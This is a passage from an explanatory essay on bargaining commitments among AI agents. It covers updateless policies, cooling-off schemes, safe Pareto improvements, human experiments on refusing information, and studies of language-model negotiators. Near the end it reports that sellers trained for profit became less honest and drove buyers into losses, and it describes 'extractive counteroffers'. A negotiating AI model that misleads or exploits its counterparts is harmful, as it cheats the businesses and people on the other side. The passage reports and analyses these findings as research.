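An agent that gives in once may invite more demands. Kokotajlo accepts that this risk is enough to prevent most bullying in ordinary life, where a child who hands over lunch money today can expect to lose it again tomorrow. The protection weakens as the stakes rise.

Suppose every later rival can see whether an agent has ever yielded. Rivals commit against an agent that has, and settle for 2 with one that hasn't. An agent facing its first committed rival can yield and get 1 now and in every later meeting, or hold course and collide now, then get 2 in every later meeting. If a collision pays 0, holding course is worthwhile when the agent expects at least two meetings in all. If a collision pays −10, the agent needs to expect at least twelve. The case for holding course is weaker if a collision could put the agent out of business, because it might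 then have no later meetings.

Reputation can also reward aggression, since a supplier known never to back down will face less resistance from its next customer. According to the folk theorem, a standard result in game theory, patient players in a repeated game can sustain almost any division that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone. So two companies that expect to trade for years can still race to commit to the division each prefers.

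### Whether a rational agent should ever avoid information

An *updateless policy* is a plan that an agent chooses based on its initial beliefs and follows even after it learns more. In the standard example, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $1,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 after heads. Before the toss, a plan to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450. After heads, paying loses $100. An updateless agent pays anyway, because paying was the better plan before the toss.

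Macé, Clifton and Kollin apply the idea to Chicken in *Open-minded updatelessness*. A rival perfectly predicts the agent's policy and moves first, and the agent sees that move before choosing its own. The agent gets 0 if the rival yields, −1 if the agent yields to a rival that holds course, and −10 if they collide. An agent that reacts sensibly to what it sees will yield to a rival that holds course, so the rival holds course. An updateless agent can instead plan to hold course whatever it sees, and the rival will predict this and yield.

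The updateless agent doesn't avoid information, so the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the idea that updatelessness means being afraid of it. In his view, an agent that learns something only finds out which part of its plan applies, and it responds as its earlier self would have wished. It should never need to stay ignorant unless another agent punishes it for knowing, and doing so should leave the punisher worse off.

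In the envelope game, the counterpart gains by leaving after the agent looks, which seems to contradict this, but it leaves only because it expects the agent to defect. If the supplier could verify that the purchasing agent would keep cooperating whatever the note contained, the agent could open every envelope and still earn 5 in the worked example. Keeping an envelope shut is useful partly because it may be easier to prove than a fixed policy.

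Martín Soto, who has worked on formal theories of updatelessness, agrees that an updateless agent can learn anything, but replies that it must still choose what information to let affect its actions. If its action depends on its rival's, it can avoid collisions, but the rival can exploit that dependence. Ignoring the rival's action prevents this manipulation but risks a crash. The agent has to choose between these policies from its initial beliefs, before reading anything, because a later choice would depend on what it had read. Other agents may have started with different beliefs.

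This can go wrong. Under Macé and colleagues' payoffs, an agent should plan to hold course if it thinks its rival is less than 10 percent likely to hold course regardless. Suppose two updateless agents both put the chance at 5 percent, and neither can predict the other. Both then hold course, which each thought the other was unlikely to do, and both get −10.

A possible compromise is for an agent to ignore certain observations but always act on the results of its own calculations. It would then never have a reason to avoid thinking. Soto objects that other agents may not adopt the same rule and could exploit an agent that does.

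Yudkowsky also doubts that competent agents would race at all, because they could make unfair demands unprofitable. Suppose two agents are dividing $10, and one demands $6 when the other considers $5 fair. The other can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the demand earns slightly less than $5 on average. The same method works in Chicken if waiters yield to a committed rival slightly less than two thirds of the time, since committing then pays less than the 2 that a waiter gets. The policy is attractive because a small disagreement about fairness destroys only part of the value. But it deters only rivals that know about it before they commit. A rival that committed early, expecting its counterparts to give in, will still collide with a waiter using this policy more than a third of the time.

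Yudkowsky expects very capable agents to find a way around such failures. Soto is less confident, because greater intelligence helps an agent cooperate but also helps it find new ways to get a larger share, and its counterparts are becoming more intelligent too. Neither has a proof, but Yudkowsky's point about information seems right for an agent choosing alone. With several agents, it is enough to avoid these failures only if the agents have roughly the same expectations of one another, and purchasing agents from competing developers may not have the same expectations.

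### Revising a plan when a new possibility appears

An agent that commits early may have overlooked a possibility entirely, rather than considered it and judged it unlikely. For example, a buying program might have planned for suppliers that respond to its policy without considering that one might never change its price. Macé and colleagues call an agent *closed-minded* if it sticks to its plan after discovering such a gap. An *open-minded* agent instead works out what probability it should have given the new possibility at the start, then follows the plan that would have been best under those revised beliefs.

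Suppose the agent in the Chicken example has never considered a rival that always holds course. It plans to hold course itself and expects its rival to yield. Then it sees the rival hold course and considers this possibility for the first time. If it decides it should have given this possibility a probability of one half, holding course is worth −5 on average and yielding −1, so it yields.

But an ordinary rival can predict this too. It will hold course to make the agent think of the stubborn type, and the agent will yield. The agent then does 1 worse than if it had been closed-minded, because a closed-minded agent would have made this rival yield. Against a rival that really is stubborn, being open-minded leaves the agent 9 better off.

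Macé and colleagues show that no policy can always be both the best plan given the agent's revised beliefs and immune to this kind of manipulation. They prefer the best plan and accept that others will sometimes exploit it. That seems reasonable if the agent's first plan was hasty, as it would be in a commitment race. In the example, this choice is worthwhile if more than one rival in ten is stubborn.

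Open-mindedness doesn't remove the pressure to commit. Macé and colleagues point out that an agent might choose to become closed-minded because a fixed policy is easier for others to simulate, and therefore a more effective commitment. They also leave open how an agent should choose its revised probabilities. A purchasing agent that sees a price stay fixed for a month has to estimate how common truly fixed programs are, and the supplier would like it to overestimate.

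### Commitments with a cooling-off period

Another proposal is to delay when commitments become binding. Agents would register their commitments with a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, which would record the time of each one. Each agent would then have a fixed period to submit a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment, and the system would open the decisions after the period ends. Only the agent that registered later would be allowed to make its decision depend on what the earlier one decided.

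Suppose Alice and Bob both commit to holding course in Chicken, and Alice registers her commitment one second earlier. Bob can submit the decision "withdraw if Alice doesn't". Alice then keeps her commitment and Bob's lapses, so Alice gets 3 and Bob gets 1, instead of 0 each. The later party can also use the delay to propose something better for both, such as paying the earlier party to withdraw.

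The decisions are sealed because Alice could otherwise announce early that she won't withdraw, which would start a new race. The proposal therefore lets anyone who learns a sealed decision before the deadline cancel the commitment. So the scheme works only if neither side learns the other's final decision early.

In the population of committers and waiters, this would end collisions, but agents would still race to commit first. If each of two committers is equally likely to register first, they average 2 each instead of 0. Committing then yields an average of 3r + 2(1 − r), or 2 + r, which is always more than the 1 + r from waiting. Every agent therefore commits, and they average 2 each if all are equally fast. If one company's agents always register first, they get 3 and their rivals get 1.

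The scheme also has to cover the commitments that matter. An agent could state its decision in public and then pay a trusted third party to seal and submit it, without showing anyone the sealed version. A developer could build a minimum price into a selling agent before the agent connects to the system. The later party might also refuse to withdraw to gain a reputation for ruthlessness. A marketplace that runs both sides' agents could deal with some of this by refusing to enforce any other kind of commitment, but it couldn't make a program flexible if its owner had written it to be inflexible.

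### Making conflict less costly

If some commitments will clash anyway, the parties can try to reduce the damage. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how the parties bargain that leaves them all at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they started with. If p stands for the original strategies, f(p) for the changed ones and U for each party's payoff, then U(f(p)) ≥ U(p) must hold for every p, and at least one party must gain for at least one p.

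For example, two countries about to fight over a territory could instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting it as war would. Another version is a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal that an agent adopts so that others will threaten that goal instead of something valuable. If a blackmailer can gain as much by threatening to delete a worthless file as by threatening to stop a factory, it can threaten the file instead, and nobody loses much if it carries out that threat.

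Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) formalized it for people who send representatives to play on their behalf.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) examines whether self-interested agents would choose such a change. In its example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their owners, with these payoffs.

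| What the assistants choose | First owner gets | Second owner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Different slots, so no meeting | 0 | 0 |

The assistants can read each other's code, but each has to submit its program before seeing the other's. If each expects the other to give way, each will insist on its owner's favourite slot, and there will be no meeting. DiGiovanni and colleagues add a renegotiation step. Each program works out what would happen if both followed their original strategies. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, such as slot 3, they adopt it. Otherwise they follow their original strategies.

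An agent loses nothing by adding this step as long as the other side doesn't treat it worse for being willing to renegotiate. The two programs might still propose different improvements, so DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program list a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other's program. An agent can safely accept outcomes that give its counterpart no more than the counterpart would have got by conceding. When both agents do this, each gets at least the payoff of its least favourite efficient outcome, which is 1 in the scheduling example.

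Some versions don't require agents to read each other's code. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) consider players who commit to letting the result of a token game determine what they do in the real one, then play the token game. Others can check afterwards whether the players kept their word. Determining whether a safe improvement exists is computationally easy in some of the cases they studied and intractable in others.

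### When a softer landing leads to higher demands

Making conflict less harmful could make agents more willing to risk it. Suppose the agents in the Chicken population adopt a fallback that gives both sides 1 whenever two committers meet. If the same half of the population still commits, the average payoff rises from 1.5 to 1.75. But as long as any agents wait, committing now yields 3r + (1 − r), or 1 + 2r, which is more than the 1 + r from waiting. Agents that respond to the new payoffs will all end up committing and get 1 each, less than the 1.5 they averaged without the fallback.

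This doesn't contradict DiGiovanni and colleagues, whose result guarantees each side only the payoff from conceding, which is 1 here. The fallback is most valuable when agents badly misjudge each other. In the population where the payoff from a collision is −10 and all agents wrongly believe the others will wait, the fallback raises everybody's payoff from −10 to 1. Where agents judge each other correctly, it could lower the average payoff from 1.92 to 1.

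In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), DiGiovanni treats higher demands from a counterpart as one of the main reasons an agent might refuse to join the scheme. The counterpart could bargain harder because it knows a fallback exists, or it could refuse the fallback and bargain harder against agents that offer one. DiGiovanni discusses two conditions that would reassure the other side. Under *participation independence*, an agent demands what it would have demanded if its counterpart hadn't joined. Under *foreknowledge independence*, it demands what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that its counterpart wouldn't join.

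An agent that expects a fallback satisfies participation independence if it demands 60 percent from everybody, whether or not they join. But it violates foreknowledge independence if it would have demanded only 50 percent had it known that its counterpart wouldn't join. Foreknowledge independence is the stricter condition, and the strictness seems to matter, because the losses in the Chicken population come from agents that commit more often once they expect a fallback.

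An owner might meet the stricter condition by withholding information from part of its system. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* mentions software that separates an agent's basic commitments from a layer that renegotiates them. If the module that sets the purchasing agent's price limit received no information about whether a fallback existed, it couldn't raise its demands because of one. It might still infer that there was a fallback, especially if the company had trained it on earlier negotiations in which deadlocks did little harm.

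The existing proofs also assume that agents commit simultaneously and that each can verify how the other's program would have behaved against different opponents. DiGiovanni says that unpublished work suggests the first assumption may be unnecessary, but that this needs checking. According to the agenda, the published procedure is flawed because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

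DiGiovanni thinks capable AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without being told to, unless they or their developers have ruled out these improvements by mistake. For good safety reasons, a developer might forbid an AI system to change its goals without human approval, which would also prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when it can't reach anybody. In the box trade, a company could make the same mistake by instructing its selling agent to reject any offer except its list price, even an offer to keep deliveries going at last year's price while the two sides argue. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives.

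## Experiments with people who may refuse information

An agent that races to commit before learning what others have done must first recognize that knowing less can help it. This isn't obvious, because more information is better in most everyday decisions. Economists have tested whether people recognize it by paying them to play games in which they can turn down free information while another player watches.

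Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025), in *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, showed pairs of participants two games and let each person choose whether to learn, for free, which one they would play. Each found out the other's choice before play began. The researchers tested three environments: two games in which the players had common interests, two in which their interests conflicted, and one of each.

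The mixed environment can show how refusing helps. The payoffs below are invented, and the two games are equally likely.

| What the players do | Game of conflict | Common-interest game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 3.5, 3.5 |
| First defects, second cooperates | 4, −4 | 1, 0 | 2.5, −2 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If neither player looks, each does best by cooperating as long as it expects the other to do the same (3.5 rather than 2.5). If only the first player looks, it always does better by defecting in the game of conflict. The second player would therefore average 0 at best by cooperating, and can get 1 for certain by defecting. It defects, so the first player does best to defect too and gets 1, which is 2.5 less than if neither had looked and both had cooperated.

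Kandel and colleagues found that participants recognised that turning down information can lead the other player to cooperate more. Their tendency to turn it down also matched the predictions for rational players. A general preference for ignorance would probably not produce this pattern, because when both possible games are of common interest, knowing which one they are in usually helps both players.

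### Refusing to see a demand

Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, measured how long people take to learn this and how much they gain from it. They recruited 254 people at the University of Copenhagen and had pairs divide 100 points. Player A demands a number of points, and then player B does. If the demands total 100 or less, each player gets what they demanded. Otherwise both get nothing.

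If B sees A's demand, B can only accept what is left or make the deal fail, so in theory A should demand 99 or 100. If A knows that B won't see the demand, A can't use it to pressure B, and an even split is the obvious choice for both. B is then like Schelling's bargainer who can't be reached by telephone.

In the main version, B first decided whether to see A's demand. A learned B's decision and then made the demand. Another version was the same except that A didn't learn B's decision. Some pairs played a version in which B decided after A had made the demand, and others played one in which B always saw it. Each person kept the same role for all 15 rounds and had a randomly chosen partner in each round.

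The B players refused to see the demand 71 percent of the time when A learned of their decision, 18 percent when A didn't learn of it, and 11 percent when B decided afterwards. Refusals in the last two versions can't have influenced A, so they give a rough idea of how often people refuse information through confusion or for reasons of their own. The table shows the average results in points.

| Version | B's decision | A's demand | A earned | B earned |
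|---|---|---|---|---|
| A learns B's decision | Not to see | 49.6 | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| A learns B's decision | To see | 63.3 | 45.9 | 31.2 |
| A doesn't learn B's decision | Not to see | 59.9 | 23.8 | 21.4 |
| A doesn't learn B's decision | To see | 59.9 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| B always sees | None | 60.2 | 48.9 | 34.6 |

B earned about 15 points more per round by openly refusing the information than by looking at it. At the experiment's exchange rate, that is roughly 54 cents a round, or $8 over the whole session, in which participants earned about $31 on average. B did worst by refusing without A's knowledge, because A demanded about 60, B demanded about 49, and the deal often collapsed. This strongly supports the theory's claim that the other side has to see the refusal.

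Players who refused may have differed from those who looked, so comparing whole versions of the game is safer than comparing these two groups. When B could openly refuse, B players averaged about 42 points, including those who looked, compared with 34.6 when they always saw the demand. A players averaged about 46 instead of 48.9. The option to refuse therefore helped B more than it hurt A.

A demanded 63.3 from a B who had chosen to look and 60.2 from a B who had no choice about looking, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. A seems to have cared only about whether B would know the demand. If A had taken the choice to look as a sign that B was greedy or suspicious, A would probably have treated the two differently.

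### How people learned to refuse

In the first round of the main version, fewer than 40 percent of the B players refused to see the demand. By the end, more than 85 percent did. Where looking was the better choice, most players looked from the start. Poulsen (2008), in an earlier write-up of the experiment titled *Learning to Make Strategic Moves*, attributed the difference to a bias that people bring into the laboratory. Poulsen argued that they assume information is good and unlearn this only when looking keeps earning them less.

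The players' individual choices fit this explanation. B players were more likely to refuse if refusing had paid them well before. They also refused more often in later rounds. In most of the statistical models, this was true even after controlling for past earnings, which suggests that some B players had worked out the structure of the game.

B players may have refused the information partly out of a desire for fairness. A player who wanted an even split could get one by refusing, so the experiment can't separate that motive from a desire for money. Poulsen replies that even a player who cared only about fairness had to understand that refusing would bring A's demand down.

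People don't learn every game this easily. Poulsen and Roos discuss an earlier experiment with two competing firms in which producing early was always the better choice. A substantial share of players still waited, and it fell only slowly. Poulsen and Roos suggest that it's easier to notice that somebody is taking most of the points than to work out how two firms' output affects their profits. A real supply contract, with its delivery dates and volume discounts, is probably closer to the harder game.

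### Why looking did less damage than the theory predicts

In theory, a B player who looks should get at most one point. In the main version, B players who looked averaged 31, because people often turn down a bad deal even when it costs them money. The next table uses the version in which B always saw the demand. A B player "accepts" by demanding no more than what is left.

| A's demand | Share of B players who accepted | A's resulting average | Acceptance rate at which A does no better than by asking for 50 |
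|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 78% | 51 | 77% |
| 70 | 68% | 48 | 71% |
| 75 | 65% | 49 | 67% |
| 80 | 30% | 24 | 63% |

The last column applies Yudkowsky's suggestion for dealing with unfair demands, which is to accept them just rarely enough that A doesn't gain by making them. It assumes that 50 is the fair share and that B always accepts a demand for 50. For demands up to 75, the participants came within three percentage points of these rates, presumably without calculating anything. A could gain almost nothing by asking for more than half.

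But this protection wasted a lot of points. Pairs in which B always saw the demand earned an average of 83.5 of the 100 points, while pairs in which B had openly refused to look earned 92.4. Both methods keep A's demands down, but refusing to look does so before A makes the demand, so fewer deals collapse.

A selling agent that accepts any price above its reservation price has no such protection. If buyers know how it works, they can demand nearly everything whenever it can see their demands. In the 100-point game, such an agent would gain about 49 points by openly refusing to look at the demand, compared with the 15 that people gained. The human results may therefore understate how much a compliant agent could gain from refusing information.

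### Whether observers trust people who don't look

In the bargaining experiment, not looking worked because B couldn't react to A's demand. Perez Escudero and colleagues proposed that not looking could also work as a signal, if people who don't look tend to be better partners. *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) tested this in two experiments. In one, participants could find out exactly how much cooperating would cost them before deciding whether to do it. In the other, the researchers measured how long participants spent considering the cost.

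In both experiments, participants who knew that others would see how they reached their decision were more likely than the others to cooperate without calculating. Jordan and colleagues also found that observers trusted uncalculating cooperators more than calculating ones, and that the uncalculating cooperators were in fact more trustworthy.

Later evidence weakens these findings. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues repeated 26 experiments on Amazon's crowdworking site Mechanical Turk, testing one central result from each. They chose most of the 26 according to how researchers had bet on the outcomes, but they picked Jordan and colleagues' experiment at random. Their retest of that experiment had 1,826 observations, against the original's 735, and found no statistically significant effect in the original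 direction. The new estimate also differed significantly from the old one.

Too small a sample is unlikely to explain the failure to reproduce the result, since Holzmeister and colleagues chose sample sizes that gave them a 90 percent chance of detecting an effect two thirds as large as the original. They caution that failing to reproduce one result doesn't necessarily count against the others in the same paper.

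In *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, Engeler and Raihani (2024) tested several of the claims separately. They preregistered their hypotheses and planned a sample of 653 decision-makers per condition. A participant first decided whether to help somebody and could check what helping would cost. An observer then decided how much money to send to that participant. The amount sent measured the observer's trust, and the participant's later behaviour showed whether that trust was deserved.

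Helpers who hadn't checked the cost were more trustworthy, but the evidence that observers trusted them more was mixed. Not checking can last as a signal only if observers reward it. If they often fail to notice the difference or don't care about it, a helper gains little by not checking.

The result may be mixed because people pay too little attention to what might tempt somebody else. In *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust*, Evans and Krueger (2014) ran two experiments in which people decided whether to trust another player with money, and in one they recorded which information the participants looked up. Participants concentrated on their own possible gains and losses and gave too little weight to the other player's temptation to betray them. A counterpart in the envelope game would have to judge that temptation correctly.

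Engeler and Raihani also studied people who could pay to punish a cheat. Punishers who didn't check the cost were no more trustworthy than those who did, but among people who decided against punishing, those who didn't check were more trustworthy. The second finding seems to go against Perez Escudero and colleagues' argument that an informed refusal is a better sign than a blind one. But declining to punish is different from defecting, and people who decline without checking the cost may just dislike hurting others. The result for punishers gives a purchasing agent little reason to expect suppliers to trust it more for carrying out threats without checking the cost.

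These experiments test the signal in a single encounter with an observer, so they don't test the envelope game's threat to end a relationship after a look. Poulsen and Roos don't test that threat either, because they gave everyone a random partner each round. The hidden fact in these studies is also never the counterpart's lasting type. Testing the prediction that a strong supplier should forgive a look would therefore require a separate experiment.

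### Refusing information to have an excuse

People also refuse information so that they can be selfish with a clearer conscience. Economists call this *moral wiggle room*. In the usual experiment, one person chooses between $6 and $5 for themselves. Taking the $6 leaves a stranger with either $1 or $5, depending on a hidden coin toss, and the person can find out which for free. Many people would give up the dollar if they knew that taking the $6 would harm the stranger, but they choose not to find out and take the $6.

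Some people keep collecting evidence until it suggests that the selfish choice is harmless, and then stop. This can leave the other person better off, because people looking for an excuse may learn more than they otherwise would, including that the selfish choice does harm.

An agent that leaves an envelope sealed gives up the chance to profit from the note inside, while the person who takes the $6 profits from not knowing. A supplier can distinguish the two cases by considering what the buyer has declined to learn. A buyer that ignores rival suppliers' prices misses out on bargains. But a buyer that never checks whether its late payments are bankrupting the box maker gives up nothing, so the box maker has no reason to reward it for not checking.

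Engeler and Raihani's second study is relevant to this distinction because participants could check how their decision would affect the other person instead of what it would cost them. The researchers expected observers to trust people less for checking the effect of helping and more for checking the effect of punishing. The results were mixed for helping and inconclusive for punishment.

### What carries over to software

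The bargaining result should carry over best to AI agents, since it depends on what B can do and not on what sort of person B is. If a buying program has reliable information that a selling program can't see its demand, it has the same reason as a human player to ask for less. Poulsen deliberately left out how anyone would commit to staying uninformed in practice. In the laboratory, the experimenters' computer showed A what B had decided and gave B no way to look later. Two companies' agents would need another way to confirm B's decision and enforce it, and with a large contract at stake, the incentive to look secretly would be far greater than it was for participants playing for a few dollars.

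The participants could also rely on a shared idea of fairness. When B openly refused to look, A demanded exactly 50 points about 90 percent of the time. The box maker and the food company have no such number, because neither knows how much the deal is worth to the other. If two agents bargain without information and each expects slightly more than the other will leave, the deal collapses. Deals often collapsed this way when B refused without A's knowledge, and those pairs together earned only 45 of the 100 points.

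The link between not looking at the cost and good character is much less likely to carry over to AI agents. In people, the trait that makes someone help without asking the cost may also make them return a stranger's money. But a developer can turn off an agent's price check with one line of configuration and change nothing else. A supplier that has learned to trust human customers who don't check the price could then trust a program that will cheat it at the first opportunity.

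An agent could learn when to refuse information faster than people do, since a developer can run thousands of practice negotiations before the first real one. But the practice has to include counterparts that respond to what the agent has looked at. If the agent trains only on tasks where information helps, such as forecasting demand or comparing quotes, it may learn the same bias the Copenhagen participants brought with them. The agent could then need many real negotiations to unlearn that bias, at the company's expense.

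## Experiments with language-model negotiators

Few experiments have let language models learn when refusing information helps them. In most, researchers write what each agent knows into its prompt and compare the resulting deals. This shows how ignorance affects an agent's results, but not whether the agent would choose ignorance or how a counterpart would respond to that choice. The main bargaining studies also treat every deal as a first meeting, so a supplier can't refuse a buyer's later order because of something the buyer looked up earlier.

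### When the uninformed side gets more

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of agents haggle over ten cheap goods, such as rice, soap and tinned tuna. They drew each agent's reservation price at random, but made sure a deal was always possible. In each of up to six rounds, both agents sent a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint of the two prices. If they hadn't traded after six rounds, both got nothing.

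The researchers told both agents, one of them or neither what the other's reservation price was. An uninformed agent knew only the range that price came from. For each of five models, two copies of the model negotiated 80 times under each condition, and at least 97 percent of the negotiations ended in a deal. The table shows the buyer's average share of the surplus, which is the gap between the two reservation prices.

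| Model | Both informed | Only the seller informed | Only the buyer informed | Neither informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 70% | 32% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 69% | 35% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 66% | 37% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 33% | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 58% | 35% | 40% |

Buyers did best when only the seller was informed and worst when only the buyer was informed. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had predicted the opposite, based on bargaining theory, in which the informed side can capture most of the surplus.

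On these figures, all five models would get a larger share of the surplus by staying uninformed, whether they buy or sell and whether or not the other side is informed. Against an informed seller, a Sonnet buyer gets 52 percent of the surplus if it is informed and 70 percent if it isn't. Against an uninformed seller, it gets 32 percent if informed and 53 percent if not. But if both sides stayed uninformed, a Sonnet buyer and seller would split the surplus about as evenly as when both are informed. Staying uninformed increases an agent's own share here but doesn't increase the two sides' combined gain.

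### Why knowledge made agents worse off

Schelling's bargainers gain from ignorance because it changes what the other side does. That is probably not the main explanation here. When only the buyer was informed, the seller's prompt didn't mention that the buyer knew its reservation price. By Neyman's argument, information that the other side doesn't know about can't hurt a player who uses it well. The informed buyers could have ignored the seller's price and bargained as they did without it, so most of their loss looks like their own mistake. (The comparison isn't perfect, because when neither side was informed, the prompts told each agent that the other was uninformed too.)

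Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the uninformed side opens with a more extreme price and the informed side moves towards it. This might work as follows with their price ranges for a kilogram of rice, where the seller's reservation price lies between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00. Suppose the actual reservation prices are $1.65 and $2.55. An informed seller opens at $2.55, because it knows the buyer won't pay more. An uninformed buyer doesn't know that the seller won't go below $1.65, so it opens at $1.20, the lowest price the seller might accept. If they meet halfway, they trade at $1.875, and the buyer gets 75 percent of the surplus. They would split the surplus evenly if both were informed and opened at $2.55 and $1.65, or if neither was and they opened at $3.00 and $1.20.

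One of the published transcripts fits this account. In a negotiation where neither side was informed, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller planned in its private notes to open near the top of the buyer's possible range. It asked $3.20 for a loaf of bread worth $2.64 to the buyer. The two settled on $2.30, which gave the seller about three quarters of the surplus. A seller that knew the buyer's limit would have had little reason to open at $3.20.

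Opening prices also mattered in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, where agents negotiated car sales. Across 123 negotiations over a sedan, the first price proposed strongly predicted the final price, while the weight each agent placed on price predicted it weakly. This is only a correlation. A better test would make informed agents open with the prices that uninformed agents choose and check whether the informed agents' disadvantage disappears.

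Another possible explanation is that agents believe each other's claims too readily. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate the informed agents' honesty from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading without technically lying. The averages were between 1.0 and 1.3. Uninformed agents were slightly too trusting, and one passage in the paper concludes that they therefore made the concessions. But the paper's own price data contradict this. Prices moved in the uninformed side's favour, so the informed agents gained nothing by trying to mislead them.

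The rules of the negotiation also matter. The theoretical prediction comes partly from games in which the informed side can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. When both sides name prices at the same time, any price between the two reservation prices can be an equilibrium. If each side expects the other to insist on $2.30, naming $2.30 is the best either can do. A side that knows the other's limit therefore doesn't have to accept a bad price. Miceli-Barone and colleagues report similar results from a preliminary test in which the agents took turns, so simultaneous offers may not be the whole explanation.

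### What training for profit changed

The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it for its share of the surplus. In one version, they trained only the seller, which knew the buyer's reservation price, and not the uninformed buyer. Before training, the buyer kept 63 percent of the surplus. Afterwards it kept about 12 percent under one training method. Under the other, the average agreed price was above the buyer's reservation price, so the buyer lost money on average. A simple check of each price against the reservation price would have prevented those losses.

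Training also made knowledge more valuable to the seller. The trained seller raised prices under all four conditions, but its profit rose when it knew the buyer's limit and fell when it didn't, presumably because it asked for too much and lost deals. The researchers had trained it only in negotiations where it knew the buyer's limit, so it may have been unprepared for the other conditions.

The trained seller also became less honest. Its honesty rating fell by 0.44 or 0.72 points, depending on the method. When one model was trained to play both roles, the split favoured the seller and fewer deals closed. In one condition, the two sides' combined gain fell from 90 to 83 percent of the surplus.

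A company shouldn't rely on its purchasing agent's ignorance to get a better price. Uninformed agents had an advantage because their informed counterparts bargained badly, and a supplier has a strong incentive to train its selling agent to bargain better.

### Can models use what they know?

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* looked more closely at how informed agents go wrong. A buyer and a seller negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery, warranty and colour. The researchers gave one agent, both or neither a ranked list of what the other wanted, and ran 100 negotiations under each condition. They used Qwen3-235B and repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. They scored each deal for each agent from 0, no better than walking away, to 1, the agent's ideal deal.

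When only the seller had the list, its average score fell from 0.45 to 0.40, while the buyer's rose from 0.65 to 0.72. The share of negotiations that ended without a deal also rose, from 13 to 22 percent. When only the buyer had the list, neither side's score changed much.

The sellers understood the list but still made the concessions described earlier for little in return. For example, the final price was about the same whether the seller or the buyer gave up its preferred model or interior.

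The researchers tried to fix this by making each agent state, before every offer, what it would give and what it wanted in return. Deals became no more efficient, and the share of informed agents' deals that failed rose from 13 to 20 percent.

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave models more elaborate help, adding one component that tracked what each side wanted and another that planned every round. In a job negotiation with several terms, this raised the normalised joint gain between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.80 to 0.90. Pairs of business-school students averaged 0.87. GPT-5, which already scored 0.96, barely improved. These scores measure what the two sides gained together, so they don't show that either learned to exploit the other.

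Models can also exploit an information advantage in simpler negotiations. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* cites an earlier study by Deng and colleagues in which models did this when haggling over price alone. An untrained agent might gain little from reading the box maker's credit file, but the box maker can't easily tell how much training the buyer's agent has had, and the profit-trained seller shows that training can quickly make a harmless agent dangerous.

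### When exact knowledge helps both sides

An agent can use knowledge of its counterpart to find a better deal for both, or to take more of the gains for itself. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) compared the two effects in ten recent models. They gave agents no information, partial information or exact information about the others' values, and had them trade goods, bargain over a price and bid in an auction.

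In the trading game, two agents exchanged goods over up to eight messages. Agents with partial information knew which good the other agent valued more. Each model traded in 90 markets at each level of information. In the auction, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price, and agents with partial information knew the order of the buyers' values and of the sellers' costs. The table shows the agents' joint gains as a percentage of the maximum.

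| Setting | Model | Partial information | Exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7 | 90.8 |
| Trade | GPT-5.1 | 97.2 | 88.4 |
| Trade | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1 | 85.6 |
| Trade | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9 | 79.0 |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6 | 92.0 |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6 | 64.1 |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4 | 62.1 |

In these trading results, exact values helped only the models that had missed many good trades without them. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 were already close to the maximum, so they had few good trades left to find and could use the extra detail mainly to compete over how the gains were divided.

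They did this partly through what Erdogan and colleagues call *extractive counteroffers*, which increase the proposer's gain compared with the previous offer but reduce the other side's gain and the total. Suppose the food company has spare warehouse bays and the box maker has spare pallets of boxes. The food company values a bay at 1 and a pallet at 3, while the box maker values a bay at 4 and a pallet at 1. If they swapped two bays for two pallets, the food company would gain 4 and the box maker 6. The food company's agent then offers one bay for two pallets. The food company would now gain 5 and the box maker 2, so the total would fall from 10 to 7.

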